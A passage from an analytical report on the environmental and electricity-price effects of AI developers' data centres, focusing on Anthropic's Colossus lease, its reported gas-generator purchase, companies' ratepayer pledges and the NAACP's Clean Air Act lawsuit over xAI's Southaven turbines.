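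Anthropic also treats the climate as a risk to its business. Hotter weather could increase the electricity and water its data centres need for cooling, and fires, hurricanes and floods could disrupt them. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* quotes the company's warning that its brand attracts "heightened scrutiny" over its perceived effects on society, health and the environment. Anthropic also warned that some investors might avoid it if they thought its environmental policies inadequate, and that sustainability goals could be costly to meet. Charlie Cray of Greenpeace USA told Grist that Anthropic at least admitted that climate change threatened its operations, but was "not taking responsibility for their own contribution".

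This is partly because a prospectus's risk section is meant to warn investors about what could lose them money, so it would not be expected to estimate asthma among the neighbours. Anthropic also said more than its landlord, whose original prospectus did not mention climate change. But a company may also use a prospectus to describe what it intends to do about its effects on others. The founder of Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, said in its 2021 prospectus that humanity's effect on the climate had inspired the company. Blaine Townsend, a sustainable-investment manager at the firm Bailard, told Raimonde that he wanted AI companies to give "a real accounting of environmental and social externalities" as well as warnings that protect them against lawsuits.

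The prospectus also shows that Anthropic is gaining more control over where its computing comes from. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which the company leases chips itself and has them installed in data centres dedicated to its use. Buildings take longer to arrange than chips but cost less, so Anthropic can secure the buildings early and decide on the chips later. A customer that commits to a building years before it opens is well placed to ask what will power it.

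Anthropic acknowledged that opposition to data centres had become better organised and noted that New York had paused state permits for large new ones. It had announced a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack to build in New York and Texas. Texas can disconnect large electricity users in an emergency. Regulators may impose conditions or charges if Anthropic's efforts to obtain power appear to burden other customers. The company referred investors to its promise to cover increases in electricity prices, although it was still working out how that would apply to leased data centres.

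### The generators

In late September the investment bank Piper Sandler announced that it had advised OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, on a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab". On 8 November the Financial Times identified the buyer as Anthropic. It reported that Anthropic had taken over OnePWR's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators from Caterpillar, along with the engineering and construction capacity to install them, but had not bought OnePWR itself. Reuters could not verify the account, and neither company commented (*Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*). If the report is accurate, this is the largest known purchase of generating equipment by an AI developer.

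Anthropic probably chose the deal mainly for speed. The average wait for a gas turbine in the United States is six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. OnePWR had placed its orders about two years earlier and then needed more money to complete them. Anthropic should get the generators within the next two years.

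Under the Carnegie model, a year's delay would cost $543 million for each 100 megawatts of capacity, or about $9.2 billion for 1.7 gigawatts. On that basis, the generators would pay for themselves if they brought that capacity forward by about four and a half months. This estimate is rough, because part of the 1.7 gigawatts will be spare capacity for breakdowns, but it shows why a developer might pay a high price for a place in a queue.

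Shakeel Hashim, the founder of the AI publication Transformer, called the purchase "pretty grim" and said that such generators were terrible for the environment. That is fair as a comment on carbon emissions, at least compared with wind or solar power. How much the generators will harm people nearby depends partly on where they will go, which Anthropic has not disclosed. According to The News International's *Anthropic secures major generator deal for AI data centers*, the original report gave neither a location nor the data centres they would supply.

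The other is whether they will have pollution controls. Running at full output for a year, 1.7 gigawatts of generation would emit about 300 tonnes of NOx at the rate measured from the controlled turbines at Abilene, or about 6,900 tonnes at the rate estimated for Southaven's uncontrolled turbines. Caterpillar's generators may be engines rather than turbines, so neither rate will be exactly right, but whether they have controls could easily matter more than the decision to buy gas generators.

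The day after the Financial Times report, the campaign group Climate Power published *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026). The group based this ranking on its own tracker of air pollution from data centres, in which Anthropic had once been one of the cleaner companies. The statement doesn't explain how the tracker divides the pollution from Colossus between landlord and tenant, and the ranking could depend heavily on that. A larger total also doesn't mean dirtier power, and Anthropic scores far above xAI on a separate tracker of how clean developers' electricity is. Climate Power also asked Anthropic to tell families what the generators would put into the air and how it would protect their health, and those questions don't depend on the ranking.

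The purchase changes Anthropic's responsibility for pollution more than the lease did. At Colossus, it could say that its landlord had chosen the turbines. If Anthropic owns and runs the new generators, it will have chosen them itself, will normally need the air permits, and will have to count the exhaust as its own emissions (Scope 1) rather than a supplier's. It could still transfer the generators to a power company to own and operate. A permit application would show which arrangement Anthropic chose, where the generators would be, and what pollution controls were planned.

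The Responsible Scaling Policy applies even less to the generators than to the lease, because buying generators gives nobody access to Claude's weights.

### The flotation

Anthropic sold shares on 18 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever. After the first day of trading it was worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Before the sale, Greenpeace accused Anthropic of asking ordinary investors to help throw the planet "into the climate furnace". Cray wanted firm climate targets and a timetable for replacing gas with renewable power. Anthropic did not respond to Grist's request for comment.

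At the Nasdaq stock exchange, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would train and deploy AI only as fast as it could be confident that the systems were safe and under human control. His promise, like the safety policy, was about models. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, observed that the company relied on gas to expand but said little about the effect on the climate. Grist cites an analysis by the research firm Integrum ESG that compared Anthropic with 14 other companies in the AI supply chain. All except Anthropic and SpaceX reported both their direct emissions and those from the electricity they bought.

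Anthropic had taken some smaller steps, but none commits it to a particular source of power. In June it joined a group of companies that fund carbon removal. It had also promised to use water-efficient cooling and to be "a responsible neighbor", and had hired a sustainability specialist from Salesforce.

Most of the residents who have spoken publicly about Colossus blame xAI, not Anthropic. However, a group called Mason County United opposes Anthropic's expansion and is fighting a data centre under construction for the company in West Virginia. HeadTopics quotes one of the group's 70 members, Elaine Matheny, asking whether people really need to cover up their farmland "so Claude can do all our thinking for us". She was objecting to the loss of land, which cleaner generators would not prevent.

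### Gas power at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Other large developers also use or plan on-site gas power, though their roles differ.

| Developer | Site | On-site gas power | Developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Southaven, for Colossus 2 | About 1,775 megawatts in July 2026 | Owns the data centre and brought in the turbines |
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | Up to 986 megawatts | Uses computing at a site that Crusoe built |
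| Meta | Ohio | 400 megawatts planned | Owns the data centre |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1, Memphis | Reportedly 15 permitted turbines | Rents the site |
| Anthropic | Unknown | 1.7 gigawatts on order | Reportedly took over the orders |

Tom's Hardware reports that Crusoe acquired 29 turbines of 34 megawatts each for Abilene. Together, they have more than half the capacity of the Southaven fleet. If Anthropic installs all its generators, it will have about as much gas capacity of its own as xAI had at Southaven in July.

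xAI's practice of installing dozens of turbines without permits is unusual among these cases, but its use of gas is not. SpaceX has gone further into the power business than the others. In July it bought APR Energy, which owns more than a gigawatt of gas and diesel generators on trailers, and it is bringing the manufacture of turbine blades in-house. Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought the energy developer Intersect at the end of 2025.

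A developer that builds through a partner can still face local disputes. Raimonde reports that in September Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events beyond a party's control, at a New Mexico campus intended to supply OpenAI. Environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had made it difficult to get power for the site.

Anthropic's arrangements are better documented than its competitors' mainly because it and SpaceX both filed prospectuses in 2026. Before SpaceX's filing, the public did not know the price of the Colossus lease or that it covered the second site. The public still does not know whether OpenAI's contract for Abilene contains any conditions on pollution, or how strict they are.

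## What do developers promise outside their safety frameworks?

Developers accept responsibility for some of the harms that their safety frameworks leave out. In February 2026, three months before it rented Colossus, Anthropic promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its US data centres caused. InfoCom's Greek report *Η Anthropic δεσμεύεται να καλύψει το ενεργειακό κόστος των data centers* (2026) says that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told NBC News that building AI responsibly had to include the infrastructure behind the technology as well as the technology itself. Microsoft and OpenAI had made similar promises in January, The Decoder reports. Developers' promises are most specific about electricity bills and water, and they have promised very little about air pollution.

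### Anthropic's electricity pledge

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* deals separately with the grid upgrades a data centre needs and its effect on the price of power. Anthropic makes a firm promise to pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its data centres, including any share that a utility would otherwise pass on to other customers. It will pay through higher monthly electricity charges.

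Anthropic's promise about electricity prices is looser. It "will work to" bring enough new generation online to match its data centres' needs, but gives no date. Where the new plants aren't running yet, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices and cover the increase. It is also investing in systems that cut its data centres' power use when grid demand peaks.

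Anthropic doesn't specify a fuel either, so it could use the 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators it reportedly bought to help keep this promise, just as it could use a wind farm. Elsewhere on its website, in a passage that the Better Data Center Project quotes, the company says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power to its energy mix, but it gives no amount or deadline.

Anthropic's clause about being a responsible neighbour includes "addressing environmental impacts" and gives water-efficient cooling as the only example. Turbine exhaust is an environmental impact, so the clause could cover it, but without a limit on emissions nobody could show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

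### Does the pledge apply to Colossus?

Anthropic makes its commitments "directly" where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own workloads. Where it leases capacity from existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. The commitments therefore do not apply directly to Colossus 1, which had been running for almost two years when Anthropic rented it.

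Anthropic restated the pledge misleadingly when it announced the lease, but that doesn't cancel the exception for leased capacity. It said the pledge covered "our data centers in the US" and left out the exception, so someone who read only the announcement might reasonably conclude that Colossus was included. But in the same announcement Anthropic calls the site SpaceX's ("their Colossus 1 data center"), and its prospectus also treats the pledge as one about the company's own data centres, according to SMARTmania.

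Colossus 2 is less clear because SpaceX has kept expanding it. Capacity that already existed when Anthropic rented it falls under the exception. If SpaceX adds a building there to run Claude, Anthropic would be working with a partner to develop a data centre for its own workloads, and the full pledge should apply to that building.

The exception also applies to Anthropic's commitment on environmental impacts. Anthropic makes all its commitments directly only at sites developed for it, and for leased sites it is exploring only how to deal with prices. People in Southaven who are worried about exhaust therefore get nothing from the pledge, even if Anthropic eventually extends its promise on prices to every building it rents.

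### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has the most detailed plan. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), it says it will ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. It argues that asking the public to help pay for AI's electricity because of AI's expected benefits would be politically unrealistic and also unfair, especially when technology companies are so profitable. In Wisconsin it supports a special rate for very large customers. It has also contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation on the grid that covers much of the Midwest, more than double what it currently uses there.

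Microsoft promises to replenish more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts. It also aims to cut its data centres' water-use intensity, the water used per unit of computing, by 40% by 2030. An intensity target does not limit total water use. If Microsoft's computing tripled while each unit needed 40% less water, its total use would still rise by 80%.

The replenishment promise is better in that respect, because it grows with the company's water use. But how much it helps depends on the project. Near Phoenix, Microsoft works with utilities to find leaking pipes, which saves drinking water right away. It also restores wetlands in the Midwest, but these refill aquifers slowly, so this kind of project would help less in a town that is short of water now.

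Microsoft's other commitments concern jobs, local taxes, and training and nonprofits. It promises not to ask for local property tax cuts. This is a real concession because the tax pays for schools and hospitals. None of the five commitments covers air pollution or noise.

The plan covers the communities where Microsoft will "build, own, and operate" data centres, a phrase the company repeated in a May handout, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft had already extended the approach to Ontario and Québec, as *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) sets out. Read literally, "build, own, and operate" excludes any building that Microsoft rents. If Anthropic bought cloud capacity from Microsoft in an existing data centre that somebody else owned, Microsoft's promise wouldn't apply because Microsoft doesn't own the building, and Anthropic's wouldn't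 apply directly because Anthropic would be leasing existing capacity. Neighbours would have to rely on whatever the building's owner had promised.

OpenAI's Stargate Community plan promises a separate plan for each Stargate site. In a statement collected in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that in every community "where we build", the company would pay its own way on energy "so our operations don't raise electricity bills for local residents". Crusoe put up the buildings at Abilene, so the promise applies there only if OpenAI counts a site built for it as one that it builds. It probably does, because Abilene is the first Stargate site and the promise would otherwise cover very little.

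### The pledge signed at the White House

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a joint promise with the US government. Anthropic did not attend the ceremony, an absence SiliconANGLE (2026) described as unsurprising because the company had recently angered President Trump.

Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies will build, bring or buy new generation to meet their data centres' demand, and pay for the power lines and other upgrades those data centres need. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power brought online for them whether they use it or not. That last promise protects households if demand for AI collapses and leaves a utility with an unneeded power plant. The companies also promise to hire locally and, whenever possible, to lend their backup generators to the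 grid in emergencies.

Trump puts the promise even more strongly in the White House's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), declaring that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. But the promise is voluntary, and POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* found no provision for independent audits or penalties, and no method for deciding whether a company has covered its costs. Mondaq's *White House's "BYOG" Policy Creates Opportunities* notes that the commitment has no stated duration either.

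In July the government added more than 200 signatories to the pledge, including 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-centre developers and 23 governors, all of them Republicans, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Adding utilities makes sense because they propose the rates that households pay, but it doesn't make the promise enforceable. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, asked Duke Energy, which had just signed, to put its promise into a tariff filed with the state's utilities commission. He told reporters that the promise would not be legally binding until then (WHQR's *Attorney General calls on Duke Energy to commit to data center protections* (2026)). A Duke spokesman replied that, with or without a new tariff, large customers would cover their own costs and help keep other customers' costs down.

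The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) credits the pledge with at least $1.4 billion in savings over 15 years for customers of NiSource, an Indiana utility, from the utility's arrangements with Amazon and Alphabet. The savings, if they arrive, will come from contracts between the utility and those companies. The pledge may well have encouraged some companies to sign, but the White House does not estimate what they would have agreed to without it.

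Protecting customers' electricity bills can also worsen air pollution, because the companies may bring any kind of power, and the quickest way to avoid burdening the grid is often to burn gas beside the data centre. The White House lists among its successes a 900-megawatt campus at Abilene that Crusoe is powering entirely with on-site gas and batteries. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised at the signing that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as its supercomputer's main source, and do the same for every additional data centre. At Southaven, xAI's own power has so far come from gas turbines, so the company could fully keep its promise to Memphis's electricity customers while increasing the NO2 its neighbours breathe.

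This is already a national pattern. The Better Data Center Project counted 177 gigawatts of gas capacity planned for data centres' own supply, and expects renewables to provide less than a fifth of the energy from data centres' own power projects by 2032.

### Comparing the promises

The promises about particular data centres and communities differ most in which sites they cover.

| Promise | Harm covered | Sites covered | How the company measures it | Who checks, and what follows a failure |
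|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's electricity pledge | Bills, with a general clause on environmental impacts | Sites developed for Anthropic; still "exploring" existing sites that it leases | Estimates by utilities and outside experts, with no stated method | No independent checker or penalty named |
| Microsoft's community plan | Bills and water | Sites Microsoft builds, owns and operates | Rates that cover its costs; water used and replenished | State commissions approve rates; Microsoft publishes its own water data; no penalty named |
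| OpenAI's statement | Bills | Communities where OpenAI builds | No method given | No checker or penalty named |
| White House pledge | Bills and the reliability of the grid | The signatories' data centres, with no rule for rented ones | No method given | No audit or penalty |

The big technology companies also have climate and water targets, which they set between 2019 and 2022, before most of the current construction.

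| Company | Climate and energy target | Water target |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Net-zero emissions by 2030, and carbon-free electricity at every hour on every grid it uses | Replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes by 2030 |
| Amazon | Net-zero emissions by 2040, and renewable power to match all its electricity | Return more water than its cloud data centres use by 2030 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and buy 100% renewable energy by 2025 | Replenish more than it consumes by 2030 |
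| Meta | Net-zero emissions across its value chain by 2030 | Restore more than it consumes by 2030 |

Microsoft (2024) said it would meet its renewable target "on a global scale". A company can do this by buying as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses, even if a data centre runs on gas every windless night. Google's hourly target is much stricter, because solar power bought at noon doesn't count towards electricity used at midnight. Neither target protects people from local exhaust. A company could offset a turbine's carbon dioxide with a wind farm in another state, but people near the turbine would still breathe its NOx.

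Rented data centres are a problem for these targets too. A company that doesn't control the building may count the emissions from its electricity in Scope 3, which covers the rest of its value chain, rather than in Scope 2, which covers the power it buys itself. Renting more can then make the company look better against a target that covers only Scope 2. Targets that cover the whole value chain, like Meta's, avoid this. The usual consequence of missing any of these targets is bad publicity.

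### How much does one data centre add to a bill?

Anthropic has promised to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on electricity prices. This is harder than paying for a power line, which has a known cost. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* gives the cost of transmission upgrades for data centres in seven mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states as $4.4 billion from 2022 to 2024. The effect on prices can only be estimated, because no one can observe what power would have cost if a data centre had never opened.

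Part of the price of electricity comes from capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays the same price for every plant in most of its region. That price was $28.92 per megawatt-day in the 2023 auction and $269.92 a year later, according to The Allegheny Front's *PA electric utility agrees to limit data center costs*. PJM blames data centres for the increase. A household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak times would pay about $32 a year at the first price and $296 at the second, if its utility passed on the whole cost.

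Suppose two companies each open an identical data centre on a grid like this one. The prices below are invented except the last, which is close to PJM's.

| Data centres on the grid | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost to one home |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $150 | $164 |
| One | $180 | $197 |
| Both | $270 | $296 |

The second data centre raises the price more than the first because the operator has already bought the cheapest capacity. Together they cost each home $131 a year, or $131 million for a million homes. If Anthropic owns one of the data centres, there are at least three defensible answers to how much it owes:

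- **$99 million**, if it compares the actual price with what the price would be if only its own data centre disappeared.
- **$33 million**, if it treats its data centre as the first to arrive and blames the rest of the increase on the other company.
- **$66 million**, if the companies split the increase equally.

If both companies used the first method, they would pay a total of $197 million, far more than the cost to households. If both used the second, they would pay a total of $66 million, leaving households with half the cost. Of these methods, only splitting the increase would make the payments match the cost. Anthropic has not said which method it will use, and it can't settle the question alone because the right payment depends on what the other company pays.

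The result depends just as much on what would have happened otherwise. If another developer would have taken Anthropic's place on the grid within months, Anthropic could claim it had hardly changed prices. This is marginal risk analysis applied to electricity, and every developer in the queue could make the same claim. A pledge to cover price increases would be nearly worthless if companies were allowed to calculate them this way.

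Benefits to other customers are another source of disagreement. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that rates should fall when a utility's sales grow faster than its costs. He adds that some utilities are trying to lock in higher rates by combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures. If Anthropic's data centre paid $40 million a year more towards existing power lines than it cost to serve, and the utility passed all of that on, each home would save $40. Under the first method, the net harm would fall from $99 to $59 per home. Under the second, each home would save $7 overall, and Anthropic would owe nothing. It seems fair to subtract only the savings that the utility passes on to customers.

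Price caps can hide the harm altogether. PJM's December 2025 auction reached its cap of $333 and still did not secure enough capacity to rule out blackouts. Once the price is at its cap, another data centre cannot raise it, so the calculated price effect is zero even though the data centre makes a shortage more likely.

PJM may soon change the calculation again. In August 2026 it asked federal regulators to approve a plan under which data centres of 50 megawatts or more would have to bring their own capacity or accept power cuts when the grid is under stress, starting in June 2027. The plan would also exclude data centres that don't bring capacity from the demand that sets the auction price. The Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, had campaigned for this. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) estimates that data centres cost consumers $29.4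 billion in recent auctions, or roughly $450 for each person PJM serves. That estimate depends on an assumption about what prices would have been without the data centres, as Anthropic's estimate will.

The headline of Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) fairly describes Anthropic's plan as short on details. Anthropic could answer most of this criticism by publishing, for each site, the electricity price it assumes would have applied without the data centre, how it divides a price increase among several companies, and how much it paid. Utilities and consumer groups could then check the calculations.

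### Do supplier codes bind a landlord?

A company can also pass its standards on to its suppliers through a code of conduct, which it typically attaches to its contracts. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to the Responsible Business Alliance, an electronics-industry group with a common code. Google and Microsoft also publish their own codes.

The Alliance wrote its code with factories in mind. Version 8.0, in force since 2024, forbids forced and child labour and normally limits the working week to 60 hours, including overtime. Manufacturers must investigate where the tin, tantalum, tungsten, gold and cobalt in their products come from. Suppliers must obtain all required environmental permits, keep them current and follow their terms, and must monitor and control air emissions, including combustion by-products. Microsoft's own code goes further on carbon by asking suppliers to report their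 emissions and plan reductions.

The code's rules on permits and emissions would fit a data-centre landlord's gas turbines almost exactly. Alliance members must ask at least their direct suppliers to adopt the code, and a company that rents out computing is, in the ordinary sense, a direct supplier to its tenant. But whether the code binds the landlord depends on the lease, and a landlord that is larger than its customer or has other customers waiting can refuse terms that include it.

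Even a signed code might not have settled much at Southaven, because the code's rule covers required permits and xAI argues that its turbines didn't require any. A tenant couldn't establish that xAI had broken the code until a court decided whether it had broken the law. To get cleaner air whatever the court decided, the tenant would need a more specific term, such as a limit on NOx per megawatt-hour or a requirement to fit SCR to every turbine.

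The labour and minerals rules are most useful further up the supply chain, where Nvidia and the cloud companies buy hardware. They are less useful to a developer that only rents computing power, because the minerals are in machines bought by the company it rents from. The developer has to rely on that company to impose a code on the manufacturer.

These supplier codes matter most for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they rent so much of their computing. Anthropic didn't mention a code when it announced the Colossus lease, though it could have added one to the contract privately. A private code might still work, since the landlord would know about it, but neighbours could not tell whether Anthropic was enforcing it.

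### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check promises best when a company carries them out through a public regulator. In Pennsylvania, the utility PPL Electric has proposed a settlement that would create a separate customer class for large data centres and make them pay for their own infrastructure. Consumer advocates, environmental groups and Walmart took part in the case, The Allegheny Front reports. If the state commission approves the settlement, its terms will be public and binding on the utility. Outsiders can check Microsoft's promise to ask for higher rates in the same way, because state commissions have to approve the rates.

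Permits are also becoming easier to trace. In May 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched an online map that shows which agency issues each environmental permit in a given place (EPA, 2026). Residents can use it to find out which agency to ask about a turbine, but it doesn't show what the data centre's tenant requested.

Water use is harder to check. Microsoft has promised to publish figures for each of its US data-centre regions, which would be much more useful than a national total. But a region can contain many buildings and more than one water source, so a town may not be able to tell how much of the region's total was used there.

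Developers disclose least about individual models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their main models, and the average was about 40 out of 100. The companies were especially secretive about the computing used in training. Ten of the 13, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed none of the information on energy use, carbon emissions or water that the index covers.

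Google is on that list even though it publishes a long environmental report every year, because the report covers the whole company and the index assesses what is disclosed about a particular model. The company's total is needed to tell whether Google is meeting its climate target, but comparing the environmental impact of training two models requires figures for each. The index measures openness rather than harm, so a company that published very bad figures would score better than one that did little harm but published nothing.

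Blaine Townsend of the investment firm Bailard told Raimonde that his firm looks for three things in an AI company's reporting: energy demand, water use, and whether its data centres are in communities that already suffer from pollution. The last is the most relevant to Memphis and the easiest for a developer to provide, since it needs only a list of sites and public data about the people who live near them. A developer that rents its data centres can publish that list as easily as one that owns them, unless its lease forbids it.

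The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices, gives them little reason to do any of this. Its first edition, in December 2024, included carbon offsets among its indicators of current harms. The 2025 editions dropped that indicator and had none for air pollution, water or electricity bills. Carbon offsets don't reduce local exhaust, so even the old indicator would have missed most of what worries people in Southaven.

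## What does the law require of operators and their customers?

A company that runs a power plant without a required permit risks daily fines and a court order to shut it down, while a company that breaks a voluntary pledge usually risks only its reputation. The legal penalties fall on the plant's owner or operator, who may not be the developer using the computers it powers. Developers also have newer legal duties, but most of these concern what their models do.

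### When a gas turbine needs a permit

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting national air-quality standards. Once the EPA approves the plan, it is enforceable as federal law. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI sets out how Mississippi's plan applies to a gas plant.

Permits are for stationary sources. EPA rules treat a gas turbine as stationary, even if it sits on a trailer, as long as it doesn't propel itself and isn't meant to be moved while it is running. The EPA's standards for new turbines cover any that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, or about 3 megawatts of heat. Every turbine in the complaint is well above that threshold.

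Mississippi requires a construction permit before anyone starts building a new stationary source, however small. It exempts fifteen categories, including recreational heaters, equipment for preparing food for sale, and mobile sources.

In an area that officially meets national standards, a plant that could emit 250 short tons or more a year of a pollutant such as NOx also needs a stricter federal permit. (The 100-ton threshold that Reuters used is for a separate operating permit.) The owner must show through modelling that the plant won't push pollution over the national limits, and the public can comment. The regulator then sets emission limits based on the best available control technology, taking cost into account. For NOx from gas turbines, that technology is usually SCR. Separate rules apply to a plant that could emit 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde.

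The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. A company can lower its potential emissions figure by accepting a permit that limits its emissions, as xAI did at Colossus 1, where the permit allows 87 tons of NOx a year. xAI voluntarily fitted SCR at Southaven, but without a permit it can't easily count the reduction, because it isn't required to keep the equipment running.

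The EPA may soon relax the rule on when construction can start. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies begin some work that causes no emissions before they have a permit, as Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) explains. A developer might then be able to pour concrete earlier, but would still need a permit to run a turbine.

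### Can a power plant be "mobile"?

On 25 July 2025, an xAI vice-president emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator to say that the company was allowed to run its planned turbines in Southaven without permits. The regulator agreed four days later. It considered the turbines exempt because each would stay on a flatbed trailer and remain on site for less than twelve months. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

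A company that asks its regulator and gets written approval has a better excuse than one that never asks. xAI also argued that states have "primary responsibility" for air quality under the Clean Air Act, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). But liability under the Act is strict, so a company can break the law even when it acts in good faith. Courts have allowed citizens to sue after a state agency decided that no permit was needed.

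In a May brief, the NAACP (2026) challenged both grounds for the exemption. Mississippi exempts mobile sources without defining them, but EPA regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, nonroad vehicle or nonroad engine. A turbine that carries nothing and cannot move itself isn't a vehicle. Large gas turbines aren't nonroad engines either, because the definition excludes engines subject to the EPA's standards for new stationary sources, as these turbines are.

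Those standards apply only to stationary turbines, but the EPA's definition expressly allows a stationary turbine to be on a vehicle, so this argument isn't circular. In January 2026 the agency added that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The turbines at Southaven are also hard to describe as mobile. The smallest model is almost 100 feet long once installed and weighs over 200,000 pounds, and xAI put the turbines on concrete pads.

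The claim that the turbines need no permit because they are temporary is even weaker. Mississippi's rules contain no exemption for temporary plants. They mention facilities that will be at a site temporarily, but only to let the state issue one permit for several locations. If intending to leave within a year were enough, a company could keep replacing one set of turbines with another and never need a permit. The regulator has since let xAI run some of the turbines for five months beyond the original twelve because the permanent ones were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). That extension is hard to reconcile with the regulator's condition that the turbines stay for less than a year.

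### The lawsuit

On 14 April 2026, the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the Southaven site. It sued under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens enforce permit rules when the government hasn't. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order better pollution controls, and impose a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

The injunction would matter more to xAI than the penalty. If the court counted every day from the arrival of the first turbines to the end of October 2026, the penalty for one violation would be at most about $57 million. Anthropic's rent at the original rate would cover that in less than two days. The penalty would go to the US Treasury, not to people living near the turbines.

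On 15 June the US government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) says that xAI's Grok is one of only three leading AI models suitable for critical military work on secret and top-secret networks. A Pentagon official stated in a declaration that Grok had helped US forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He warned that a shortage of energy or spare computing capacity would seriously affect the military's tools. Mississippi supported the motion, saying a shutdown would disrupt its economy.

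The government's legal argument was broader than its argument about Grok. It said that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, so its right to join a citizen suit must include a right to dismiss one. It also said the court should not review its reasons. If that argument succeeded, a president could stop a Clean Air Act suit against any company, even one with no connection to defence.

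Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on 19 October. She let the government join the suit but found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let the government end it alone, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports. She also ruled that the national-security concerns were irrelevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

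On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan. She also found that the NAACP had the right to sue and that citizen suits are constitutional. The NAACP still has to prove its facts, so this isn't a final judgment against xAI. But most of the important facts come from emails that xAI's consultants sent to the state, so xAI has few defenses left unless a higher court overturns the ruling on mobile sources.

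The turbines can keep running in the meantime. By the end of October, the judge had not decided whether to order a temporary shutdown. The national-security argument may come up again in that decision, because the court has to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. One weakness in the argument is that SpaceX rents some of the same computing capacity to Anthropic, and could end the lease with 90 days' notice if the military needed more of it for Grok.

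Mississippi's regulator said the ruling did not bind it because it was not a party to the case, and that it would make its policies comply with the law once the litigation ended (La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). The regulator has been stricter about water. In August it cited MZX Tech for starting construction on about 30 acres without the permits that protect streams from runoff, and said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day.

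On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal the ruling that it could not end the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). An appeal could affect many other companies, because if courts uphold the ruling on mobile sources, developers elsewhere will find it much harder to run trailer-mounted turbines while they wait for permits.

### Can a tenant be liable?

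Anthropic is not a defendant in the case, and renting computing power alone probably does not make it liable. But the Clean Air Act covers more than a plant's owner. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2026) noted in *United States v. EES Coke Battery* that an owner or operator is anyone who "owns, leases, operates, controls, or supervises a stationary source".

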